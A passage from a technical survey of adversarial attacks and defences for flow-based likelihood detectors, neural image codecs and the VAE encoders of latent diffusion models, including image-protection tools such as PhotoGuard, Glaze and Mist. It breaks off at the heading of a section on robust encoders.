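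But random noise can also worsen a flow model's score. Li and Kluger (2022), in *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, moved every pixel of CIFAR-10 images up or down by one level at random. The score rose from 3.09 to 4.08 for the flow model Flow++ and from 2.98 to 4.02 for DenseFlow, another flow model. Both increases are about 1, compared with 2.9 for the attack on GLOW with the same budget, although the models differ.

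The second attack raises the likelihood of an abnormal image. Pope and colleagues started with images of uniformly random pixels. No model can give such images an average score below 8 bits per dimension. With a budget of eight levels, the researchers obtained scores comparable to those of real images. One altered noise image scored 4.2, which is better than the average score of photographs after the first attack with a one-level budget. The evidence for the second attack is weaker, because they reported examples rather than averages and did not try realistic anomalies, such as a scan of a diseased organ.

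Some of the largest numbers are also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, GLOW's average score reached 320 with a budget of four levels and two million with a budget of eight. Pope and colleagues noticed that repeated evaluations gave different results at budgets of eight or more. They did not determine the true values, but considered the trend clear.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found that a flow that is invertible in theory may not be invertible on a computer. A coupling layer can multiply some values by a number close to zero, and undoing the layer then magnifies tiny rounding errors. When they ran images forwards and backwards through a GLOW model trained on CIFAR-10, the error was infinite for every noise image they tried, and for 25% to 39% of the images in three collections of textures, places and small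 photographs. The Residual Flow, a different design that limits the Lipschitz constants of its layers, never failed in this way.

According to Behrmann and colleagues, the change-of-variables formula no longer applies when this happens, so the likelihood becomes meaningless. That casts doubt on both GLOW's scores for altered noise images and the two million figure. But a detector would still act on the faulty number, so this doesn't help the defender.

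### Why small changes have large effects

To explain the sensitivity, Pope and colleagues studied a linear flow, for which the data have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $K$. The log-likelihood is then

$$L(x)=\text{constant}-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The last term squares the input's deviation from the mean in each principal direction and divides the result by the variance in that direction.

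Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 along one direction and 1 along another. Moving a point from the mean by 0.1 along the first direction takes it 10 standard deviations away and lowers its log-likelihood by $10^2/2=50$ nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), which makes it about $5\times10^{21}$ times less likely. The same move along the second direction lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats. The best attack on a point at the mean therefore moves it along the direction in which the data vary least. If the data vary equally in all directions, the best attack pushes a point straight away from the mean.

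Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so images vary little in their finest detail. A faint pattern of pixel-to-pixel differences is hard for a person to see, but it moves the image in directions in which photographs vary little. Li and Kluger similarly concluded that likelihood models put too much weight on the last bit of each pixel.

An attacker can also use narrow directions to hide an anomaly. Suppose 100 directions have standard deviation 0.01 and one has standard deviation 1. Ordinary variation in the narrow directions puts a typical normal input about 50 nats below the maximum log-likelihood. An anomaly that is 10 standard deviations from the mean in the wide direction loses another 50. The attacker can recover 50 nats by moving the anomaly to the mean in only the narrow directions, which takes a change with an $L_2$ norm of about 0.1. The anomaly is then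 as likely as a normal input. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) similarly explains that, even without an attacker, flows can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to familiar data because the unfamiliar data may lie closer than usual to the peak in the low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood.

### Adversarial training widens the distribution

Pope and colleagues then worked out what adversarial training does to a linear flow whose data have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in all $n$ directions. The attack pushes every training point away from the mean by $\epsilon$. A Gaussian fitted to the attacked points keeps the old mean, but its variance is larger by the factor

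$$1+\alpha=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(r+k)^2\big]}{n},$$

where $r$ is a clean point's distance from the mean and $k=\epsilon/\sigma$ is the budget, both measured in standard deviations.

In one dimension, with $\sigma=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the model's variance grows by a factor of about 117, which raises its standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.108. Moving a point from the mean by 0.1 now lowers its log-likelihood by 0.43 nats instead of 50. However, the log-likelihood of clean data falls by 1.9 nats on average, because the model spreads its probability over a wider range. A detector based on the new model would also miss a real fault that moved a reading by 0.1.

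The researchers proved that enough rounds of this training can keep the drop below any chosen level with high probability. Their proof assumes the variance grows by the same factor in every round. If the budget stayed fixed and every round started from the original data, the variance would stop growing after the first round, since the attack would push each point the same distance each time.

Adversarial training fails against a universal perturbation, which shifts every input in the same way. For example, if a model has a standard deviation of 0.01, training it on inputs shifted by 0.1 moves its mean by 0.1 but leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The model is as sensitive as before, and the clean data now lie 10 standard deviations from its mean.

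### Mixing clean and attacked images

Pope and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training of GLOW with a hybrid version, in which half the images in each batch are clean and half are attacked. During training, both used a 10-step attack with a budget of eight levels. The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension.

| Data | Attack budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Hybrid training |
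|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| LSUN | 0 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| LSUN | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| LSUN | 4 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| LSUN | 8 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Hybrid training gives almost the same protection against strong attacks but raises the bits per dimension of clean images much less, by 0.2 instead of 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.5 instead of 2.0 on LSUN. Mixing clean and attacked images in this way had not worked for classifiers.

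A flow may succeed because it can learn a distribution with a narrow peak on top of a wide base. In the one-dimensional example, this could be an equal mixture of the Gaussians with standard deviations 0.01 and 0.108. The mixture always has at least half the density of the narrow Gaussian, so clean data lose at most 0.69 nats. Moving a point from the mean by 0.1 lowers its log-likelihood by about 2.9 nats, compared with 0.43 after adversarial training and 50 under the narrow Gaussian alone.

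The scores for GLOW are consistent with this. A change of one level raised the hybrid model's score by 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on LSUN, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the adversarially trained model. The hybrid model's score rose slowly after that. A detector using this score would still have to either raise false alarms for barely altered images or set a looser threshold. Pope and colleagues did not report whether either kind of training helps against attacks that make abnormal images look likely.

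Li and Kluger trained another kind of likelihood model on images with varying amounts of random noise. In their most resistant version, randomly changing every pixel's value by one level raised the score on CIFAR-10 by 0.71 instead of 1.08, but the score on clean images was 0.29 worse. They did not test deliberate attacks.

### Few later attacks

There has been little direct follow-up. Recent papers still propose flow likelihoods as detectors, but they mostly deal with failures that occur without an attacker. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to stop flows from giving unfamiliar data high likelihoods. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses flow likelihoods to detect attempts to steal a model, and warns that users must first check whether a high or a low likelihood is suspicious in their own data.

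The clearest later test is in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024). The researchers knew of no earlier attacks on anomaly detectors other than autoencoders. Two of the detectors they attacked, CFlow and FastFlow, apply a flow to features that another network extracts from photographs of industrial products. With a budget of two levels, the attack raised the anomaly scores of normal images and lowered those of images with defects. On a standard set of 15 product types, FastFlow's average AUROC fell from 98.5% to 2.3%, and CFlow's fell from 96.0% to 0, which means that CFlow scored every altered image with a defect as more normal than every altered normal image.

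Adversarial training did not make FastFlow robust. On a second dataset, its AUROC under attack was 11.7% without this training and 4.9% with it. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of anomalies to train on, much as Erba and colleagues did for industrial detectors. Cao and colleagues' own detector, based on a diffusion model and reconstruction error, kept an average AUROC of 81.1% on the first dataset.

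Kumar and colleagues instead added a gate to the flow. If a statistical test finds that an input looks abnormal, the gate switches off the coupling layers, which lowers the likelihood. They report that this detects outliers, including adversarial attacks. But the gate's value is either 0 or 1, so it hides the gradient as rounding does, and only an attack designed for the gate could show how robust the defence is.

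Other models that provide likelihoods have similar weaknesses. PixelCNN calculates an exact likelihood by predicting each pixel from the ones before it. *PixelDefend* (2017) used it to detect attacks on classifiers, which tend to lower an image's likelihood. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, confirmed that a likelihood threshold caught 99.7% of such attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% false alarms. When they changed the attack to raise the likelihood as well as fool the classifier, the same threshold caught none, and the altered images had higher likelihoods than the originals.

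For VAEs, *Provably robust deep generative models* (Condessa and Kolter, 2020) develops a training method with a guarantee against attacks within a given budget. The method starts with the range of values that each pixel could take within that budget and calculates the possible range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For instance, if two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that doubles the first and subtracts the second must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The final ranges give a minimum for the VAE's usual lower bound on the log-likelihood, and training raises this minimum.

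With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, PGD lowered an ordinary VAE's bound from −28 to −114 on a sample of MNIST digits. For a model trained with the same budget, it fell only from −41 to −50. The protection worsens results on clean images, especially on CIFAR-10, where the average bound dropped from −76 to −139 and the guaranteed value was only −297. The guarantee covers only attacks that lower the likelihood. Condessa and Kolter did not address attacks that make abnormal inputs look normal, which they left to future work because it is hard to describe every possible abnormal input in advance.

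## Learned image compression

Like flow models, neural image compressors estimate probabilities, but they use these estimates to store data in fewer bits. An attacker can therefore make the file larger by making an image's latent code look improbable, and can also spoil the decompressed image.

Neural compression closely resembles the sender-and-receiver scenario that Kos and colleagues imagined, and it is now entering practical use. According to *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, the best neural methods match the quality of H.266, a recent conventional standard, with about a fifth fewer bits. There are already two neural standards, JPEG AI and IEEE 1857.11. Standards have to be public, so researchers usually assume a white-box attacker.

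### How a neural codec stores an image

A codec is a program that compresses and decompresses data. A neural codec is an autoencoder with two extra steps between the encoder and the decoder. It first rounds every entry of the latent code to a whole number, $\hat y=\mathrm{round}(E(x))$. An entropy coder then writes these numbers as a string of bits, using a learned probability model called the entropy model. A number with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so likely numbers are cheap to store. Training minimises

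$$-\log_2 p(\hat y)+\lambda\,d\big(x,D(\hat y)\big).$$

The first term is the bit rate, and the second is the reconstruction error, which codec researchers call distortion. A larger $\lambda$ gives better pictures and bigger files. Developers often train several versions of a codec with different values of $\lambda$.

The simplest entropy model, called factorised, gives each entry of the code a fixed distribution, whatever the image. A hyperprior adds a small second code to the file, which the decoder uses to predict a mean and standard deviation for each entry of the main code. Some codecs also have a context model, which uses the entries already decoded to improve these predictions.

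Better predictions save bits, but an attacker can corrupt them too. If the model predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an entry of 0 has a probability of 0.38 and takes 1.4 bits, while an entry of 5 has a probability of about 3 in a million and takes 18 bits. The attacker can increase the number of bits by changing either the entry or the prediction.

To get a usable gradient, both training and attacks replace the rounding with a smooth substitute, such as adding random noise.

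Researchers measure file size in bits per pixel (bpp). An uncompressed colour image takes 24 bpp, and the codecs below usually take less than 1. Researchers often measure picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{mean squared error})$ decibels (dB) for pixel values between 0 and 1. At 30 dB a typical pixel is wrong by about 8 levels out of 255, at 20 dB by about 25, and at 10 dB by about 80.

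### Inflating the file

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked six codec designs in *MALICE*, each at six quality settings, to make the compressed files larger. Such attacks aim to fill up a device's storage or network connection. They used up to 600 small gradient steps to raise the entropy model's estimate of the bit rate, and limited the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation to an average of about 7 levels per pixel value. The table shows how many times larger the files became, averaged over the 24 photographs of the Kodak test set. Each range covers the six quality settings.

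| Codec design | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 1.6–2.5 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Hyperprior, standard deviations only | 4.0–6.6 | 1.3–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Hyperprior, means and standard deviations | 3.5–32.7 | 1.3–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| MBT-2018 (hyperprior and context model) | 17.1–56.3 | 1.4–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Cheng 2020, without attention | 6.0–30.1 | 1.4–1.8 | 1.0–1.3 |
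| Cheng 2020, with attention | 2.8–8.6 | 1.4–1.8 | 1.0–1.2 |

The largest increase in bit rate was 56-fold, from 0.11 to 6.2 bits per pixel (bpp), for MBT-2018 at its lowest quality setting. One hyperprior model reached 21.7 bpp, almost the rate of an uncompressed image. The decoded pictures hardly changed at low quality settings, so a user might notice only that the files took up more space.

For the black-box attack, the researchers built a small network that imitates the conventional JPEG format and attacked that network instead of the codecs themselves. The altered images produced files up to 1.95 times larger with the neural codecs and up to 1.53 times larger with JPEG. JPEG resisted the attack better than most of the neural codecs, even though the network was modelled on it.

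Liu and colleagues concluded that more accurate entropy models are less robust and that attention modules, which reweight a network's internal features, improve robustness. Their results for the two versions of the Cheng codec support the conclusion about attention. However, when they added attention to the factorised codec, attacks increased its file sizes by a slightly larger factor at every quality setting. The attacked files were still slightly smaller than those produced without attention, because attention had improved compression.

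### Spoiling the picture

Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, showed that small perturbations could severely distort the images that neural codecs decode. Sui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*, then tried to make the perturbations harder to see. They maximised the distance between the original and decoded images while penalising perturbations that changed the image's coarse structure, because people notice changes in fine detail less.

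When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 32 levels, the quality of the decoded pictures from four codecs fell to between 5.9 and 12.1 dB, which leaves little recognisable. MBT-2018 was the worst case. Its altered inputs had an average MS-SSIM (a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images) of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for the decoded pictures.

The word "imperceptible" in the title of Sui and colleagues' paper overstates how well the changes were hidden. The altered inputs had a PSNR of only 20 to 22 dB relative to the originals, so a typical pixel had changed by 19 to 26 levels, whereas many attacks on classifiers change no pixel by more than 8. Sui and colleagues also judged from example images that MBT-2018 was one of the more robust codecs, although it had the largest drop in their measurements.

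Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a smaller budget of about 8 levels in *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*. PGD reduced the PSNR by 62% for the Cheng codec without attention, but by only 21% for the version with attention.

They also passed images made against neural codecs to H.266. One set reduced the Cheng codec's PSNR from 35 to 8.5 dB but H.266's only from 46 to 43.6 dB. H.266 kept the picture intact by using more bits, which made its files 3.6 times larger. Images designed to inflate MBT-2018's files made H.266's nearly four times larger. Any fine noise is hard to compress, so part of this growth probably doesn't come from weaknesses that the two kinds of codec share.

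An attacker may also want the codec to output a particular picture, as in the early attacks on VAEs. *Control Your View* (2026) deals with this kind of manipulation in high-resolution images.

### Attacking size and quality together

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, combined the two aims by maximising

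$$\gamma_r\,\mathrm{rate}(x+\delta)+\gamma_d\,\mathrm{distortion}(x+\delta)$$

for six choices of the weights $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_d$. They tested eight codecs in two situations. In one, the attacker knows which compression setting the victim will use. In the other, a single altered image has to work at all six settings. The table shows the average damage to five of the codecs.

| Codec | Known setting: extra bpp | Known setting: extra squared error | All settings: extra bpp | All settings: extra squared error |
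|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 (factorised) | 0.3 | 2,158 | 0.2 | 119 |
| MBT-2018 | 8.5 | 649 | 1.2 | 72 |
| Cheng 2020, with attention | 1.5 | 434 | 0.5 | 96 |
| Cai 2022 (variable rate) | 7.6 | 311 | 5.2 | 137 |
| Zou 2022 (transformer) | 12.5 | 180 | 1.4 | 76 |

The factorised codec, which looked very robust in *MALICE*, had the smallest increase in file size of the eight codecs but the largest increase in distortion. The reverse was true of the transformer codec. For some codecs, a joint attack on file size and distortion damaged the picture more than an attack on distortion alone.

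Not knowing the compression setting made the attacker's task much harder, except against codecs like Cai 2022. These use one set of weights for every setting, so a perturbation that works at one setting is more likely to work at the others.

To find which part of each codec was responsible, Wu and colleagues replaced some of the attacked image's internal features with those of the clean image. For MBT-2018, an attack on file size had raised the rate to 13.7 bpp. Restoring the clean main code lowered it only to 13.5 bpp, but restoring the clean hyperprior lowered it to 0.8 bpp, which showed that the attack had worked almost entirely by corrupting the predictions. In an older hyperprior codec, the two replacements helped about equally.

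Distortion came from a different source, the decoder's inverse normalisation layers, which amplified perturbations more than any other layers. They multiply each value by a factor that grows with the activity of the other channels. The two codecs without these layers, Cai 2022 and Zou 2022, had the smallest increases in distortion when the attacker knew the setting.

### NIC-RobustBench

The results of these studies are hard to compare because they used different budgets, objectives and quality measures. *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 families of neural codecs, in 47 variants, under the same conditions. The experiments took about 25,000 GPU hours. The toolkit, first released in 2025, has 8 attacks, 6 attack objectives and 9 defences. It also includes JPEG AI, which *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024) had already compared with other codecs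 under six attacks.

Let $C(x)$ be the picture that comes out of the whole codec, and $q(a,b)$ a measure of how good image $b$ looks compared with image $a$. The benchmark's new score for quality lost after compression is

$$\delta_{\text{score}}=q\big(x,C(x)\big)-q\big(x',C(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image. If the codec's output scores 90 against a clean input and 70 against an altered one, the loss is 20 points. The score ignores how visible the perturbation is. An older score, from Chen and Ma's work, takes this into account:

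$$\Delta_{\text{score}}=q(x,x')-q\big(C(x),C(x')\big).$$

It is positive if the two images differ more after compression than before, which means that the codec has amplified the perturbation.

The table gives both scores for attacks that maximise the difference between the altered image and its own reconstruction. The quality measure is VMAF, which runs from 0 to 100 and is designed to match human judgement. Higher scores in the table mean a more fragile codec.

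| Codec | Design | $\delta_{\text{score}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{score}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | Diffusion decoder | 23.9 | 40.1 |
| Cheng 2020, without attention | Convolutional | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| QRes-VAE | Hierarchical VAE | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| HiFiC | Trained with a discriminator | 6.1 | 15.6 |
| JPEG AI, simpler version | Standard | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| ELIC | Convolutional, context model | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| Cheng 2020, with attention | Convolutional | 2.4 | 4.0 |
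| JPEG AI, more complex version | Standard | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| MBT-2018 | Convolutional, context model | 1.6 | 2.8 |

CDC was by far the most fragile. MBT-2018 lost the least quality but was the family most vulnerable to attacks on file size, as in *MALICE*. The Cheng codec did much worse without attention, a result now found in three studies.

Bychkov and colleagues conclude that generative codecs (CDC, QRes-VAE and HiFiC) are among the most vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They suggest that these codecs rely on a latent representation of the whole image, so a small perturbation can change the entire code and, with it, the entire reconstruction. Other codecs work more locally, which would confine the damage to part of the image.

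Model size could also explain the result. Across the variants, larger models tended to be easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.72, and some generative codecs are large. Bychkov and colleagues answer that QRes-VAE is much more fragile than ELIC, which has a similar number of parameters, but this is a single pair of codecs that differ in many other ways. The Cheng codec also does not fit their explanation, because it is not generative but came second by $\delta_{\text{score}}$. Measuring how far a local perturbation spreads through each codec would test their explanation more directly.

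They also report that, within a family, the variants that compress most are the most robust, perhaps because they blur away the perturbation. But this depends on the measure, since MBT-2018 lost 2.2 VMAF points at its strongest compression and only 0.7 at its weakest.

Perturbations transferred well between variants of the same codec, especially for CDC, and to some extent between different codecs. Two standard query-based black-box attacks did almost no damage, even with 10,000 queries per image. Most attacks also had little effect on classification or depth estimation from the decoded images, though they impaired object detection more. The main exception was the attack on the high-quality version of QRes-VAE, which reduced a classifier's accuracy by 19 percentage points.

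Even without an attack, JPEG AI produces severe artefacts on certain ordinary photographs, and a few of these artefacts resemble those caused by attacks.

### Cleaning the image first

Most defences in the benchmark transform the image before compression and, where possible, reverse the change afterwards. The simplest flips the image. Chen and Ma's self-ensemble tries eight flips and rotations and keeps the result closest to the input. Three others use a neural network to remove the perturbation. One of these, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model.

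DISCO, another purifying network, gave the best average results, and DiffPure gave the most consistent ones. Flipping the image also did well and took less than a millisecond, compared with about 300 milliseconds for DiffPure. Random rotations and shifts introduced their own errors at the edges.

The success of flipping calls for caution, because an attacker who knows about a fixed flip can flip the image, attack the ordinary codec and flip the result back, so the defence should offer no protection. Bychkov and colleagues define adaptive attacks on the whole defended codec, but they attribute the flip's success to perturbations not transferring to the flipped image, which would matter only if the attacker had ignored the flip.

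Cleaning also has drawbacks. Most of the defences changed the balance between file size and quality on clean images. In many cases the undefended codec had the better balance even on attacked images, because the purifying networks add artefacts that the codec then has to store.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Bychkov and colleagues' benchmark does not cover adversarial training because they found no publicly available codecs that use it. Zhu and colleagues took the two codecs that were most vulnerable in their experiments and trained them on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They measured each codec's training loss, which combines bit rate and distortion.

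| Codec and attack | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Attacked images, before | Attacked images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng 2020 without attention, quality | 1.10 | 1.69 | 74.1 | 3.32 |
| MBT-2018, file size | 0.43 | 0.58 | 3.81 | 0.56 |

The training removed most of the damage but raised the loss on clean images by 54% and 34%, a serious drawback for a program whose purpose is efficiency. Wu and colleagues also found that it made all eight of their codecs less efficient. The training needs to include attacks on both file size and distortion. For MBT-2018, training against joint attacks reduced the average increase in file size from 8.5 to 0.5 bpp, while training only against attacks on distortion reduced it to 3.8 bpp.

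Adversarial training can add far fewer bits on clean images than Zhu and colleagues' training did. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* reports that TinyLIC, a small codec, needed 0.41% fewer bits than H.266 at equal quality on the Kodak images without adversarial training. With one form of adversarial training it needed 0.75% more bits than H.266, and with another it needed 0.20% fewer. These figures cover only clean images, so they do not show that the second form protects as well as Zhu and colleagues' training. In October 2026, the survey still found no common protocol for testing robustness.

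### Repairing the code during compression

A codec can also be defended without retraining. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust each incoming image before storing it, to lower the usual sum of bit rate and distortion. This resembles the search for a better code in APAE, the anomaly detector described earlier. The adjustment protected most codecs about as well as adversarial training did, and because it left the weights unchanged, it did not harm results on clean images. It worked less well on the variable-rate codecs, where the optimisation was unstable. However, the attacker in these tests did not take the adjustment into account.

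*Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026) found that one or two large refinement steps were often enough to undo an attack that had taken 400 steps. The defender doesn't need the original image, because a codec is meant to reproduce its input and the altered image can therefore serve as the target.

With a max-norm budget of 16 levels, a 400-step PGD attack reduced the image quality of undefended codecs to an average of 9.9 dB and raised their average file size to 18.0 bpp. With one repair step, the averages were about 25 dB and 12 bpp. The attack worked about equally well with exact and approximate gradients, which is some evidence that the defence does more than hide the gradient. The repair protected image quality much better than file size, since 12 bpp is still half the size of an uncompressed image.

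## Image encoders in latent diffusion models

Many image generators contain a VAE that compresses pictures, much as a neural codec does. The attacker may be an artist or the subject of a photograph. They add a small perturbation to a picture before posting it online, hoping to stop others from using a generator to edit the picture or imitate its style. A more robust model makes this perturbation less effective.

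### How a latent diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. A latent diffusion model does this to latent codes instead of pixels. Its VAE encoder first turns an image $x$ into a code $z_0=E(x)$. During training, the model adds noise to this code, and after $t$ steps it has

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

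Here $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. A second network, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy code, the step number and usually a text description. It learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|_2^2 .$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes it over many steps guided by the text, and passes the result through the VAE's decoder. Working on codes saves a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion, an openly available model first released in 2022, turns a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image contains.

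To edit a picture, the model encodes it, adds some noise to the code and removes the noise, guided by a new text description. Users can also adapt the model to imitate a person or a style using a few example pictures. Textual inversion learns a new "word" for the person or style and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights. All of these methods pass the pictures through the VAE encoder, which they normally leave unchanged because the denoiser has learned to work with its codes.

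### Protecting a picture

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which offers two attacks. One, the encoder attack, is a targeted latent attack like the first ones on VAEs, and its target can be a plain grey image. The denoiser then starts from a code that contains little of the original picture, so the edit looks unrealistic. The researchers used 200 steps of PGD and let each pixel value change by up to 16 levels out of 255.

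The text prompt still guides the denoiser, however. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion to turn a protected photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding scene, the result looked wrong but still showed the men in wedding suits. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack instead makes the whole model's final output resemble the target image, and the suits no longer appeared. Computing the gradient for this attack through every denoising step needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor had, so the researchers used only a few steps.

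Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals. The average structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the diffusion attack. Random noise of the same size gave 0.75. They described the edits of pictures with random noise as almost identical to the normal ones, but 0.75 is well below 1, so part of the difference under attack comes from the editor's sensitivity to any change.

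Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, argued that PhotoGuard wastes much of its perturbation on shapes and positions, when an artist needs to disguise only the style. Glaze first uses an existing model $\Omega$ to make a copy of the artwork in another style $T$, such as Van Gogh's. It then solves

$$\min_\delta\|E(x+\delta)-E(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)\le p .$$

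Glaze (Shan et al., 2023) is designed to protect artists from image generators that imitate their style. It makes a copy of an artwork in a different style, then slightly alters the original so that the image encoder gives it a code close to the copy's. Glaze limits the visible change using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person. The artwork and its copy show the same scene, so their codes differ mainly in style. A generator fine-tuned on the protected artworks therefore learns the wrong style for that artist.

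More than 1,100 people, mostly artists, took part in the evaluation. For private works by four current artists, participants judged the protection successful in 94% of ratings, compared with 5% for unprotected works. When artists protected only a quarter of their online work, the figure was still 87%.

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvDM, an attack that needs no target image. It alters the picture to make it as improbable as possible under the diffusion model. The exact probability is too hard to compute, so AdvDM maximises the model's training loss instead, which is similar to attacking the bound on a VAE's likelihood. Each step draws new random noise and a new timestep $t$.

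In one test, the researchers used textual inversion to learn from photographs of aeroplanes. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble the training images, fell from 0.66 without protection to 0.30 with a budget of 2 levels, 0.09 with 4 levels and 0.04 with 8.

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the two approaches by maximising

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|_2^2-\|E(x+\delta)-E(x_{\text{target}})\|_2 ,$$

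where $x_{\text{target}}$ is the target image and $w$ sets the weight of the denoiser's error. They tested it on paintings by Van Gogh. Against DreamBooth, precision fell from 0.88 to 0.38 with the denoiser's error alone, to 0.26 with the encoder term alone, and to 0.04 with the best combination. Against textual inversion, the denoiser's error alone did as well as any combination. Each figure comes from only 50 generated images, so small differences mean little.

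Liang and Wu's explanation is that DreamBooth changes the denoiser, which weakens a perturbation designed for the old one, but leaves the encoder unchanged. Of the four target images they tried, a black one was the least effective, and images with strong contrast worked better.

Many variations followed. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, lists 16 methods from 2023 and 2024.

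### Evidence that the encoder is the weak part

In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023), Xue, Liang and colleagues found that AdvDM works mostly by attacking the encoder, although it maximises the denoiser's error. For AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, the largest change in the code was up to 10 times the largest change in the pixels, measured on a common scale. Edits of protected pictures also had the same blurs and patterns as pictures that had passed through the encoder and decoder without the denoiser.

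When Xue and colleagues perturbed the latent code directly, with a budget nearly 10 times the usual one for pixels, the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. Their protection method therefore skips the gradient through the denoiser, which halved the time and memory needed without weakening the protection.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, ran a similar test on DreamBooth. They modified an existing protection method to perturb the latent codes, so that it could no longer use the encoder's gradient, and it lost much of its effect. After training on the perturbed codes, Stable Diffusion generated images that differed little from the pictures those codes decode into, which suggests that it had learned from them almost normally. The experiment was small and the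 paper illustrates it with examples, but its result agrees with the earlier one.

If the encoder is the weak part, a diffusion model without one should be much harder to attack. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tested this by comparing three latent diffusion models with three that work directly on pixels. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the edited images, where a higher score means worse edits. Attack budgets are in pixel levels out of 255.

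| Model | Works on | No attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Transformer | Codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Codes | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

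The attacks made the latent models' edits much worse and hardly affected the pixel models' scores. The models also differ in training data, design and resolution, but such a clear split between the two groups is hard to explain by those differences alone.

Xue and Chen suggest that the denoiser resists adversarial perturbations because it has trained on noise of many strengths. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that a budget of 16 levels is about 0.125. When $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, a pixel-based denoiser receives a perturbation of at most 0.09 per pixel, mixed with noise whose standard deviation is 0.71. If an encoder had first made the perturbation 10 times larger, it would be 0.88 and stand out from the noise. Training on noise probably does not fully explain the resistance, because a deliberate perturbation can have a far larger effect than random noise of the same size.

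The pixel models may also be less robust than these tests suggest. Diffusion purifiers, which rely on the same kind of model, scored lower under stronger attacks than they had in early evaluations. Yang and colleagues designed a perturbation for a pixel-based diffusion model, targeting the fine detail that the model controls least. They report that it distorted the final images more than other protections did when a purifier had processed the pictures first. But they could not produce the large structural changes that are possible by attacking an encoder.

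### Encoders trained to resist

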